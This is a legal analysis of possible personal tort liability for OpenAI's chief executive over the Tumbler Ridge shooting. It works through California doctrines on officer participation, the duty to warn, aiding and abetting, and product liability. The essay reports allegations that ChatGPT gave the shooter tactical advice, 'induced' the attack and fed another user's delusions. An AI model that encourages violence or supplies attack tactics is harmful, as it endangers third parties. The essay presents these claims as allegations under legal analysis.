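Under California's rule of personal participation, an officer's liability for a tort (a wrong for which the injured person can sue) depends on his own conduct, not his job title. How much any email or testimony about Altman would help the plaintiffs therefore depends on what it shows about his own conduct. The plaintiffs sued in California, but a judge could still decide that British Columbia's law governs the dispute.

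The rule comes from the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. An agent is liable for his own wrongs even when he commits them for his employer. If a delivery driver carelessly hits a pedestrian, both he and the company that employs him owe her damages. California courts regard directors and officers as agents of their company, so they too are liable for wrongs they commit on its behalf.

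### The lights at Village Green

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn* (1986). Frances T. owned a unit in a condominium complex that had a wave of burglaries, robberies and car thefts in 1980. A burglar broke into her unit that April, and she blamed the poor lighting outside. She and her neighbors asked for more lights that spring. The association's board had begun looking into the lighting but had done nothing more by late August, so she put up her own lights.

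The site manager told her to take down her new lights because they broke the complex's rules on alterations. On October 1 she asked the board to let her keep them until it improved the general lighting. The board refused and gave her until October 6 to remove them. The new lights shared a circuit with the original ones, so she could not turn off one set without the other. On October 8 she obeyed the order by cutting power to both. That night an intruder entered her darkened unit, raped her and robbed her.

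She sued the association and the individual directors. The trial judge dismissed the whole case before anyone had presented evidence. The Supreme Court revived her negligence claim against both the association and the directors by four votes to two, though it agreed that she had no claim for breach of contract or of fiduciary duty. At that stage the court had to assume her account was true, so it never decided whether the directors had been careless.

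The court said a director can be liable if he specifically authorised, directed or took part in the wrongful conduct, or if he knew, or reasonably should have known, of a danger under his control and carelessly failed to deal with it. Frances T. had alleged enough to meet both tests. She alleged that the directors made a crime more likely by ordering her to turn off her lights, and that they failed to fix the poor lighting for about six months although they knew about the crime wave.

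The court cited an earlier case about a sawmill as an example of a failure to act. The manager had warned the company's president that a line was badly secured and might fall, as it had before. The president did not act within a reasonable time, the line fell, and he was personally liable to the person it injured.

A plaintiff who proves that a director took part, or ignored a danger, must also prove that an ordinarily prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. The court added that directors are not liable unless their conduct was "clearly unreasonable under the circumstances known to them at that time." A director may follow expert advice or leave a decision to a better-placed subordinate if doing so is reasonable. "Clearly unreasonable" sounds more forgiving than the ordinary prudence test, and Altman's lawyers would presumably emphasize it.

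### How far the case resembles Tumbler Ridge

In both cases, the plaintiffs say people in charge had a warning of violence, turned down a request to act on it, and left others exposed to a criminal. The earlier case helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs because the court did not excuse the directors just because a stranger committed the crime, or accept that enforcing the complex's rules automatically made their order reasonable. OpenAI's leaders also had a rule, the "credible and imminent" threshold, and the plaintiffs can argue that following it does not prove the leaders acted with care.

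But Frances T. lived in the complex that the directors managed. The court compared the association to a landlord, which has a duty to care for residents' safety in the areas it controls. OpenAI had no such relationship with the students of Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, but the shooter, Van Rootselaar, was its user. Justice Stanley Mosk wrote in dissent that nobody has to protect others from a criminal without a special relationship to either the victim or the criminal. The plaintiffs may therefore have to base their negligence claim on OpenAI's relationship with the shooter.

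OpenAI also had less control over the danger than the board did. The board alone could change the lighting in the common areas. OpenAI controlled ChatGPT and could close an account, but it did not control Van Rootselaar's home, her access to guns or what the police would do with a report. The plaintiffs' best answer is that OpenAI controlled information the police did not have.

It also matters whether the defendants created a danger or failed to reduce one. Chief Justice Rose Bird explained in a concurring opinion that courts more readily find a duty when someone has added to the risk. The alleged rush to release GPT-4o is more like the order to turn off the lights, because Altman would have helped put a dangerous product into people's hands. The referral decision is more like leaving the bad lighting in place.

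Bird thought that directors who began an investigation and then carelessly dropped it had actively taken part in the association's negligence. The plaintiffs could say the same about OpenAI's review of the account, though the comparison is loose because OpenAI finished its review and made a decision. She also relied on a test under which an officer takes on the company's duty to protect someone if the company assigns him that duty and he accepts it. The September plaintiffs' allegation that Altman signs off on reports to the police would fit this test well. But no other justice joined Bird's opinion, and the majority mentioned this reasoning only in a footnote, as an alternative that some courts had used.

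### Why holding the office is not enough

If Frances T. had alleged only that the directors were in charge of the property, she would have lost. The Supreme Court of California distinguished the directors' broad duty to supervise, which they owed to the association, from their narrower duty not to injure others. It warned that a plaintiff could claim directors had ratified, expressly or by implication, almost anything their company did. Rushlow's allegation that Altman ratified the referral decision would therefore not be enough without supporting facts.

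The Supreme Court of California had set out the basic limit 16 years earlier, in *United States Liab. Ins. v. Haidinger-Hayes, Inc* (1970). V. M. Haidinger, the president of an insurance agency, personally reviewed a dock company's records, negotiated its policy and set the premium at $1.05 per $100 of payroll. The premium was far too low, and the insurer that the agency represented lost at least $137,606. The court upheld the judgment against the agency but reversed the one against Haidinger.

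It wrote that officers are not liable "merely by reason of their official position, unless they participate in the wrong" or authorise or direct it. A federal judge in the Northern District of California, where the Tumbler Ridge cases are pending, quoted that sentence in 2025.

The result is a little surprising, because Haidinger had participated about as much as anyone could. The court explained that he had carelessly performed a duty he owed to his own company, but the insurer had to show that he had breached a duty he owed to the insurer. The court also observed that judges had mostly held officers liable for active participation when someone was physically injured, and the insurer had only lost money.

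That distinction favors the Tumbler Ridge families, because they are suing over deaths and gunshot wounds. British Columbia looks more like the insurer, because it is suing partly over its costs, such as a new school. But the distinction is not absolute. In the California Court of Appeal's *Michaelis v. Benavides* (1998), property owners sued over work that had caused rainwater to flood their yard and collect around the foundation. The appeal court held that the trial judge was wrong to think the Haidinger ruling barred outsiders from suing company officers for negligence over economic losses.

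### When ignorance protects an officer

An officer who knew nothing of a wrong is usually not personally liable for it. The Supreme Court of California quoted a rule that an officer is not liable for torts "of which he has no knowledge," but it also allowed a claim over dangers that a director "reasonably should have known" about. These statements fit together best if the exception covers only a particular danger whose signs were in front of him. If it covered every danger that a more attentive executive might have discovered, it would bring back the liability for general supervision that the court rejected.

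The California Court of Appeal's *PMC, Inc. v. Kadisha* (2000) shows what counts as knowing approval. The managers of a company that made plastic food containers left to start a competitor, allegedly with the company's trade secrets and designs. After the company sued them, three investors paid $1.25 million for half of the new business and took three of its five board seats. The investors swore that they had never authorised anything unlawful, and the trial judge dismissed the claims against them.

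The appeal court reversed that ruling. The investors had known about the lawsuit and had evidence that the new company was a copy of the old one, so a jury could find that they knowingly bought and ran a business built on stolen information. The court held that an officer can take part in a wrong through "knowing consent to or approval of unlawful acts," rejecting the investors' argument that they could be liable only if they had personally used the secrets, for instance by designing products. Under that rule, Altman could be liable without having reviewed Van Rootselaar's account himself, if he knew what the reviewers had found and approved the decision not to report it.

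The investors also said they had relied on an investigation that found no wrongdoing. But the man who ran it never spoke to the leader of the departing managers, and the expert they hired did not look into how the company had designed its products. The California Court of Appeal left a jury to decide whether relying on this work was reasonable. If Altman says his staff assured him about the account, his lawyers will have to show what the staff had examined.

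For trade secrets, the court said it was enough that the investors had "reason to know" of the theft. That lower standard comes from the trade secrets statute, but the court also cited older cases in which directors were liable for taking other people's money or shares when they should have known. The ruling is weaker support for holding Altman responsible for a decision about the police that nobody told him of.

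### Veil piercing and the business judgment rule

Personal participation is different from piercing the corporate veil, though people sometimes confuse the two. A company's shareholders normally risk only the money they invested. A court pierces the veil when it makes them pay the company's debts, usually because they treated the company as an extension of themselves and it would be unjust to let them avoid liability. Typical evidence is that they mixed its money with their own or left it without enough to meet its likely debts.

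The plaintiffs do not have to pierce the corporate veil to hold Altman liable. They are suing him over his own alleged conduct, so he could be liable even if OpenAI is well funded and keeps perfect books. Veil piercing, by contrast, could make an owner pay for the company's wrong even if he had never heard of it or the victim.

The business judgment rule shields directors from liability when their honest and reasonably informed decisions turn out badly for the company. The Village Green directors argued that California's statutory version also protected them from Frances T.'s tort claim. The Supreme Court of California rejected this, reasoning that shareholders choose to accept the risk of bad management, while a tort victim usually has no choice about the risk and gets nothing in return for it.

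Mosk reasonably objected that if outsiders can hold directors to a stricter standard, careful directors will have to meet it all the time, because almost everything they do affects both the company and outsiders. The more lenient standard that the legislature gave them will then be of little use. The majority replied that he had not found a case from any state that applied the business judgment rule to injured outsiders. It also restored some of directors' protection by letting them rely on reasonable advice.

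The court wrote that officers must avoid unreasonable risks to other people even when shareholders would approve of the risks. Altman therefore could not defeat a victim's claim just by showing that an early launch, or silence about a user, was good for OpenAI.

### What the plaintiffs must put in a complaint

The plaintiffs' allegations against Altman must survive a motion to dismiss before they can reach a jury. In federal court, where the plaintiffs sued, the test comes from two US Supreme Court rulings, Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) and Ashcroft v. Iqbal (2009). A plaintiff must allege facts that, if true, make it plausible that the defendant is liable. At this stage, the judge accepts those facts as true but disregards bare conclusions, such as a statement that Altman was negligent.

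The Iqbal ruling also concerned people at the top of an organisation. Javaid Iqbal, whom the US government detained after the attacks of September 11, 2001, sued the attorney general and the FBI director over his treatment. He alleged that the attorney general was the "principal architect" of a discriminatory policy. The court held that such labels were not enough and that Iqbal had to plead facts about what each official had done himself. His claims were constitutional, but judges use the same test in ordinary injury cases.

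The federal pleading standard is stricter than the one Frances T. faced in state court. She could get past the first stage by alleging that each director had taken part, and she had a letter from the board to support that allegation. A federal judge will probably want more detail about how Altman took part, even though California law would still determine whether his conduct was wrongful.

Plaintiffs may plead an allegation "on information and belief" when the defendant holds the facts, or when other facts make the belief plausible. The federal appeals court that covers California applied this rule in Soo Park v. Thompson (2017). The rule is sensible because people outside a company cannot be expected to quote its private emails, but using the phrase does not establish that the allegation is true.

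Altman has already benefited from this limit. In a dispute over the OpenAI name, a rival company brought trademark claims against him and co-founder Greg Brockman personally. Courthouse News' *Trademark infringement case against OpenAI can proceed* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed those claims but let the one against OpenAI proceed. She wrote that statements on information and belief "without additional facts are too conclusory to credit," and that Altman's general influence did not show that he had taken part. The remaining allegations concerned an email he had received, one meeting, and his later interest in buying the rival's rights.

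The judge was deciding a trademark claim, so her ruling does not control a negligence case. But Rushlow's lawyers face a gap similar to the one she identified, because they have to connect Altman's position at OpenAI to something he did about one account.

They also cannot count on finding the missing facts later. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in the same federal district, accusing it of stealing trade secrets through employees it had hired. According to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*, xAI's lawyers argued that they would not have evidence of OpenAI's encouragement until discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit anyway, pointing out that allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself" were "notably absent," as quoted in Reuters' *US judge dismisses xAI trade-secrets lawsuit against rival OpenAI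 for now* (2026).

Lin let xAI amend its complaint, which is common after a first dismissal. xAI filed the new version in March 2026. She dismissed it in June, this time without permission to amend, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. If a judge found the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' allegations about Altman insufficient, they would probably also be allowed to amend, but they would have to add facts.

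Courts object to complaints that lump all the defendants together. If a plaintiff writes that "defendants" ignored a warning, an individual defendant cannot tell what he is accused of doing, and the judge cannot tell whether the accusation against him is plausible. The Village Green majority similarly said that Frances T. would have to prove that each director had been negligent, and that any director could respond that he had opposed the order or had no part in it.

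Gebala's lawyers avoid the worst version of this problem by naming Altman, but they do not distinguish his role from the other leaders' roles. They also admit that they do not know which leaders made the decision, which makes the problem worse.

The September version is better suited to this test. If the judge accepts the alleged sign-off routine as fact, Altman plausibly dealt with this account too. Kwon's denial would not normally count at this stage, because the judge considers the plaintiffs' allegations without weighing the defendants' evidence against them. Much would depend on whether the plaintiffs explain how they know about the routine.

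The GPT-4o claim may be easier to plead, even though the public evidence for it is weak, because it alleges specific acts by Altman himself, who is said to have moved a launch date and overruled staff who wanted more testing. A judge could well accept that allegation for now without asking for witnesses. The plaintiffs would still have to plead a plausible link between those acts and the shooting.

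### Three possible findings about Altman

If a jury finds that Altman approved the shortened testing of GPT-4o, he could not avoid liability just by saying that he acted for OpenAI, because he took part in the decision himself. But approving a tight schedule is not in itself a tort. The jury would also have to decide whether a prudent person with his information would have allowed more time, and whether more time would have made a difference to the shooting.

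Altman's defense would depend on what his staff had told him. If they said a week of testing was enough and that OpenAI could launch an earlier, tested version if something went wrong, he could argue that he reasonably relied on them. If they told him the tests were inadequate and he overruled them, that argument would be much weaker. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the danger he should have recognized was related to violent users.

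The most damaging of the three findings would be that someone told Altman about the account and the safety team's advice, and that he agreed not to report the account. He would then have knowingly approved the decision, even if someone else first proposed it, and the plaintiffs could also argue that he failed to act on a specific danger.

Altman would still have defenses. As part of the negligence claim itself, the plaintiffs would have to establish that he owed a duty to people he had never met. The jury would also judge him on what he was told. "We banned a user who was writing about guns" is a much weaker warning than "Our reviewers think she may kill people, and they want to call the RCMP." If his lawyers and safety staff disagreed with each other, he could say that he reasonably followed one side. But if everyone with relevant expertise wanted to call the RCMP and he refused to protect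 the company's image, it is hard to see what advice he could claim to have relied on.

Finally, if Altman learned of the account only after the shooting, he could not have taken part in the referral decision, and being chief executive would not by itself make him liable for it. The plaintiffs would also have difficulty arguing that he later ratified the decision, because he publicly apologized for the company's failure to report. They might argue that he should have known OpenAI's reporting rules would miss dangerous users, but they would need evidence of a specific warning about the rules, because a general duty to run the company well is not enough. He would probably win on the claim about not reporting to the police, but the claim about GPT-4o would remain because it does not depend on whether he knew of Van Rootselaar.

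The important question is whether Altman knew about the account before the attack on February 10, 2026. If he was not told in June 2025 but heard about it that autumn, he would have had no part in the original decision, but he could still have told someone to call the RCMP. The plaintiffs could sue him for failing to do so.

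## How each legal claim applies to Altman as an individual

An officer is personally liable for a tort he took part in, so the plaintiffs have to show both that there was a tort and that Altman participated in it. In M.G. v. Altman, Gebala's lawyers bring nine claims, each against every defendant. Some of them overlap, so they are easiest to follow in seven groups. Almost all of them depend on the allegations that Altman rushed GPT-4o to release and that he overruled the staff who wanted to call the police, or at least ratified the decision not to call.

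| Claim | What the plaintiffs must prove | What Altman's liability would rest on | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | A duty to protect the victims, and carelessness that caused their injuries | Overruling the safety team, or ratifying the decision | OpenAI had no tie to the victims |
| Aiding and abetting | Actual knowledge of the shooter's wrong, and substantial help with it | Either act | Nothing public suggests he knew of a planned attack |
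| Negligent design | Careless design or testing that caused the injuries | Cutting GPT-4o's safety testing | Longer testing might have changed nothing |
| Strict product liability | A defective product, supplied by the defendant, that caused the injuries | Putting GPT-4o on the market | He may not count as a maker or seller |
| Negligent entrustment | Supplying something dangerous to a person known to be unfit to use it | Letting the shooter have access | OpenAI had closed her account |
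| Negligent undertaking | Taking on a protective task, doing it carelessly and leaving others worse off | Controlling reports to the police | Nobody in the town relied on OpenAI |
| Unfair competition | An unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice that cost the plaintiff money or property | Directing the practice | A gunshot wound is not a lost purchase |

Families of the dead also sue for wrongful death, which in California lets close relatives recover for their own losses, such as the loss of financial support and companionship. An estate can separately bring a "survival" claim, which is one the dead person could have brought if she had lived. To hold Altman liable under either claim, the families still have to prove one of the wrongs above and his part in it.

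### Failure to warn the police

Someone who learns that another person may commit a crime usually has no legal duty to call the police. The best-known exception comes from the Supreme Court of California's decision in Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976).

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley, that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then told the staff to take no further steps to confine Poddar. About two months later Poddar killed Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

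The court held that when a therapist realises, or by the standards of his profession should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else, he must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, he may have to warn the victim, notify the police or do something else. This duty comes from his relationship with the patient, so it applies even if he has never met the victim. This helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs because OpenAI's only relationship was with Van Rootselaar.

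Gebala's lawyers argue that ChatGPT acted as the user's therapist. This argument has some merit. Judge Corley's order on the chat logs described a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems, and a chatbot that answers such a person at length does some of what a therapist does. But the Tarasoff court relied on therapists' professional training in judging whether a patient is dangerous, and OpenAI never agreed to treat anyone. The reviewers who read the user's messages had never spoken to her. They look more like the campus police, who had met Poddar and knew why Moore was worried. The court found that even those officers had no special relationship with him and therefore no duty to warn.

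The plaintiffs may do better with an argument about control. In Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued two sports bodies. The Supreme Court of California left in place a ruling that the taekwondo federation could owe them a duty of care because it could control the coach's conduct, but that the US Olympic Committee owed them no such duty. The court also confirmed that a judge who finds a special relationship must then weigh policy considerations, including how foreseeable the harm was and how heavy a burden the duty would impose.

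OpenAI could control Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT, and did so when it banned her. But closing a ChatGPT account does not keep anyone out of a school, whereas barring a coach from competitions separates him from athletes he might abuse.

Another difficulty is that she may not have identified a victim. In Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980), a county released a juvenile offender to his mother although he had said he would kill a young child in the neighborhood, and he killed a boy within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police, the local parents or his mother, because he had not threatened a specific person. California's legislature later adopted a similar limit for therapists, who are generally liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim.

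If Van Rootselaar came no closer to naming a target than her reported questions about a shopping mall, the children at her old school were not identifiable victims. The comparison with therapists could therefore hurt the plaintiffs' case. If a judge accepts it, OpenAI will ask for the same protection that therapists have.

OpenAI has already fought a similar claim in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reported that the company said it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. It is harder for OpenAI to argue that it could not have known about Tumbler Ridge, because its employees read the shooter's messages and debated whether to call the police. The argument that it had no duty to warn is still a serious defense.

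Even if OpenAI had a duty to report, it is unclear whether Altman did too. Tarasoff gives the plaintiffs some support because the court did not limit the claim to Moore, Poddar's therapist. It said the parents had alleged the necessary relationship between Poddar and Powelson, who had supervised the treatment. A senior person who told his staff to do nothing could therefore share their duty.

If the plaintiffs prove that Altman signed off on reports to the police, he would resemble Powelson, although Powelson was a psychiatrist supervising a particular patient's care. If Altman had no regular part in these decisions and never heard of the account, he is closer to the university's governing board, which was answerable as the employer for what its staff had done. Altman does not have that liability, because OpenAI employs the safety team.

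### Aiding and abetting

To hold Altman liable for aiding and abetting, the plaintiffs must show that he knew Van Rootselaar was committing or about to commit a wrong and gave her substantial assistance or encouragement. In Casey v. U.S. Bank (2005), a trustee for a looted company sued banks that the looters had used. The California Court of Appeal held that a defendant must actually know of the specific wrong, and that it was not enough to allege generally that the banks knew of illegal conduct.

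That is a very hard test for the plaintiffs to meet. Altman could not have known about the shooting when OpenAI released GPT-4o, 21 months earlier. Even if he had read every message on the first account in June 2025, he would have known that a user was talking about gun violence, and perhaps that she was dangerous, but nothing reported so far suggests the messages described an attack on her old school the following February.

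The assistance element of aiding and abetting is also a problem for the plaintiffs, because failing to stop the shooter by calling the police is different from helping her. In Fiol v. Doellstedt (1996), the California Court of Appeal held that a supervisor who knew about sexual harassment and did not prevent it had not aided and abetted it.

The US Supreme Court was similarly strict in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued three technology companies under a federal anti-terrorism law, saying the companies knew the group used their platforms. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the relatives had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack. The companies had given the group the same services they gave everyone else.

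ChatGPT composes its own replies, unlike a platform that carries other people's posts. According to The Guardian (2026), the September plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT "induced" Van Rootselaar to carry out the attack. If a person had given her the tactical advice that Mother Jones described, it would be natural to call him an accomplice. The plaintiffs could argue that OpenAI should be treated as knowing whatever she told ChatGPT.

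Treating ChatGPT like an employee would be a bold extension of the law. Courts often attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, but they do not then attribute it to everyone else who works there, so a judge who accepted the extension would still need evidence of what Altman himself knew.

The plaintiffs can point to one encouraging decision about AI, Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025). In that case, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, the app's two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project say Judge Anne Conway found they had adequately alleged that Google had "actual knowledge" of the chatbot's harms and significantly assisted Character Technologies.

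Google was accused of helping a company put a harmful product on the market, while OpenAI and Altman are accused of helping a killer. The plaintiffs therefore need to show that the defendants knew what she was going to do, which is much more than knowing that a chatbot can be bad for teenagers.

In a similar claim, Florida accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, including the one at Florida State University, NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reported in June. The filing shows that other lawyers think the theory is worth pursuing, but it is not a ruling. Aiding and abetting is still the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs' weakest major claim against Altman.

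### Negligent design

Gebala's lawyers allege that the defendants had a duty "not to rush a dangerous product to market." This claim fits Altman better than the other claims do because it rests on a decision that he himself allegedly made about OpenAI's own product.

A company must take reasonable care when it designs and tests a product, and a jury compares the likelihood and seriousness of harm with the burden of preventing it. Negligence law has no separate rule against rushing, so the length of testing does not by itself determine whether a company is liable. The plaintiffs therefore need to identify something about GPT-4o that a careful developer would have found and fixed, such as a tendency to keep discussing violence with a distressed teenager. The rushed testing helps explain how OpenAI might have missed such a flaw.

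A manufacturer's duty can extend to bystanders as well as customers, but courts are cautious about imposing one when a user does the harm. In Modisette v. Apple (2018), a driver using the FaceTime video app crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her family argued that Apple should have made the app stop working for drivers. The California Court of Appeal held that Apple owed them no duty and that its design was not the legal cause of the crash. OpenAI can argue that Gebala's injuries are even further removed from its product, because Van Rootselaar shot people on purpose.

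The plaintiffs' best reply is probably Weirum v. RKO General (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court held the station liable because its broadcast had created the risk by encouraging listeners to race.

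FaceTime did not encourage anyone to use it while driving. The radio station case is therefore the better comparison if the logs show that ChatGPT encouraged Van Rootselaar, while the Apple case is closer if ChatGPT only answered questions she could have typed into a search engine. Unlike the station, which broadcast its contest to the public, OpenAI did not know what ChatGPT was telling her on the second account.

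OpenAI also has a free speech defense. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died at Florida State University is opposing the company's use of the First Amendment in her lawsuit. Conway rejected a similar defense in Garcia, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech," as quoted by Futurism. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Another company could still give a better explanation. The radio station also raised the First Amendment, but the Supreme Court of California did not accept that it excused encouraging people to be reckless.

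The case against Altman depends on the allegation that he shortened the tests over his staff's objections. If Murati or the executives as a group set the date, the plaintiffs would need to show that Altman at least approved it knowing what the testers had said.

According to the National Law Review, a California court has coordinated twelve other cases alleging that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing. California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), which Judge Stephen Murphy signed on February 3, includes the Raine family's case. Coordination avoids duplicated work, but it did not require Murphy to decide whether a rushed launch is negligent.

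In one of the twelve, as in Tumbler Ridge, a ChatGPT user killed someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The bank handling her estate claims that OpenAI and Altman are liable for what her son did, Courthouse News reported. The bank alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including the belief that people were trying to kill him.

Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court, and in March the defendants, including Altman, tried to have the case dismissed or paused. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April because the state case would not resolve all the claims. Seeborg works in the same federal district as Corley, but his ruling was about managing two overlapping suits, so it does not help her decide whether a chatbot company is liable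 for a user's violence.

### Strict product liability

Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless. The plaintiffs would therefore not have to argue about how much testing was reasonable in May 2024.

California has two main tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in another foreseeable way. Under the second, if the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that the Raine family uses a version of the consumer test against ChatGPT. The second test may appeal more to Gebala's lawyers because OpenAI would have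 to justify its choices. OpenAI could respond that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without hurting anyone.

A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning, but this claim is hard to apply to a mass shooting. A warning that ChatGPT might encourage violence would have gone to Van Rootselaar, who had no reason to heed it, and the people she shot would never have seen it.

#### Whether ChatGPT is a product

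Strict liability applies to products, and OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a service or a source of ideas. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But it suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product.

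Conway drew a similar line in Garcia. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she treated the Character.AI app as a product so long as the alleged defect came from its design and not from ideas or expressions within it. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, she was extending judges' existing approach to social media, which was to look at what a particular feature does instead of asking whether software in general is a product.

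Her ruling helps the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, but it comes from a trial court in Florida and does not bind Corley. California judges have also disagreed about whether product liability applies to social media. In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in the same federal district as Corley, let some product claims go ahead, while Judge Carolyn Kuhl, in a state court in Los Angeles, rejected product liability but allowed negligence claims.

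It is also hard to separate a chatbot's design from the ideas it expresses. If ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar tactical advice, OpenAI will argue that the advice was expression. The plaintiffs will argue that the defect was a system that kept giving her the advice, or that let a banned user start using it again. They would be wise to focus on features such as account controls, which they can describe without asking a jury to judge individual statements by ChatGPT.

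#### Whether Altman is a maker or seller

Strict liability covers the businesses that bring a product to market, including manufacturers, distributors and shops. Courts created it partly because a business can insure against injuries and spread the cost across its prices. An individual executive cannot do that, and Altman does not sell ChatGPT in his own name.

California courts sometimes hold companies strictly liable for a defective product even if they didn't make or sell it. In Bay Summit Community Association v. Shell Oil (1996), Shell had made a raw material used in leaky plumbing systems and had helped promote the systems. The California Court of Appeal held that such a company can be strictly liable if it benefited financially from the sale, was necessary to bringing the product to market, and could substantially influence how others made or distributed it.

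Altman could plausibly meet the last two conditions, since he ran OpenAI and allegedly chose GPT-4o's release date. Whether he meets the financial condition is less certain, because he told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. If that was still true in the relevant period, his lawyers can argue that he did not benefit directly from ChatGPT's sales. They can also argue that the test is meant for separate businesses, not the people who work in them.

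The plaintiffs could skip this test and argue that Altman took part in OpenAI's tort. But personal participation normally depends on what the officer did wrong, and strict liability does not require wrongdoing. If helping to release a defective product were enough, engineers and salespeople would be at risk too. A judge who wants to avoid that result would probably require proof that Altman knew of the defect or was careless about it, and this claim would then add little to the negligent design claim.

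Garcia is the closest recent precedent for suing individuals. Conway let the mother's product claims proceed against Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, according to Futurism. The Tech Justice Law Project called that part of the decision "especially notable" because the founders' personal involvement brought them within the court's jurisdiction, its power to hear a case against them. That does not resolve whether a founder counts as a manufacturer, and Conway may never have to decide that question in Garcia because Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, according to AWKO Law's *When the Chatbot Becomes the Defendant*.

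If Corley applies British Columbia's law, the strict liability claim against Altman will probably fail, because Canadian common law generally requires an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was negligent.

### Entrustment, undertaking and unfair competition

Negligent entrustment usually involves cars or guns. A man who lends his car to a friend he knows is drunk can be liable if the friend hits someone. Gebala's lawyers make the same argument about ChatGPT, saying the defendants let someone they knew was dangerous use it.

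OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT after its staff read her messages, but she regained access by opening another account. The plaintiffs can argue that a company that bans someone for discussing violence should make sure she cannot sign up again. To hold Altman liable, though, they would have to show that he knew about her, or that he knew dangerous users were returning and did nothing about it.

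The claim would be stronger against a company that ignored warnings and left an account open. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) for a woman suing as Jane Doe begins with negligent entrustment and also names Altman. She says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge quickly ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI said it suspended the account when it was first informed of the situation, a day before she sued. The order was an emergency measure, so it does not establish that access to a chatbot can be "entrusted" the way a car can.

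A claim of negligent undertaking alleges that the defendant volunteered to protect others and did it badly. A lifeguard with no obligation to watch a beach can be liable if he says he will watch it and then wanders off, because swimmers may have relied on him. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took on such a task by monitoring conversations for threats and setting up a process for reporting them to the police.

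Someone who volunteers to help and does it carelessly is generally liable only if he increased the danger, took over a duty that somebody else owed the victims, or led people to rely on him. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge lowered their guard because OpenAI was reading ChatGPT conversations, and the RCMP kept all its usual powers and duties. OpenAI can reasonably say the town was no worse off than if OpenAI had never reviewed the account. This argument is a little uncomfortable, because it would make a company that never reviews conversations safer from lawsuits than one that does. Altman would also have the defense that OpenAI took on the task and he did not.

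The Unfair Competition Law claim is narrower because a private plaintiff must have lost money or property through the business practice, and can get a court order or the return of money but not damages for an injury. Gebala would have to explain what money or property she lost through OpenAI's marketing or safety promises. California courts also hold executives liable under this law only for practices they took part in or controlled. Since OpenAI runs the referral system, an order against Altman would add little to an order against the company.

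### What a call to the police might have changed

The plaintiffs also have to prove causation for every claim that seeks damages. Under California law, they must show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injury, which ordinarily means that the injury would not have happened without it. The province's lawyers wrote that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented" the shooting, but a jury would have to find that a call probably would have prevented it.

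Altman's lawyers will say, correctly, that Van Rootselaar caused the deaths, but that is not a complete defense. A crime does not excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that kind of crime is what made his conduct careless. The reason to tell the police about someone who talks about shooting people is that she might do it, so if OpenAI had a duty to report, it would make little sense to excuse the company because the shooting happened.

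It is harder to say what the RCMP would have done. In its motions, OpenAI has said the shooting involves "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools," as quoted by Weichel. It also told the court that much of the causation evidence is in British Columbia, according to MLex. OpenAI made these points to argue that the cases belong in Canada, but they also suggest that at trial it would defend itself by asking what others knew and failed to do.

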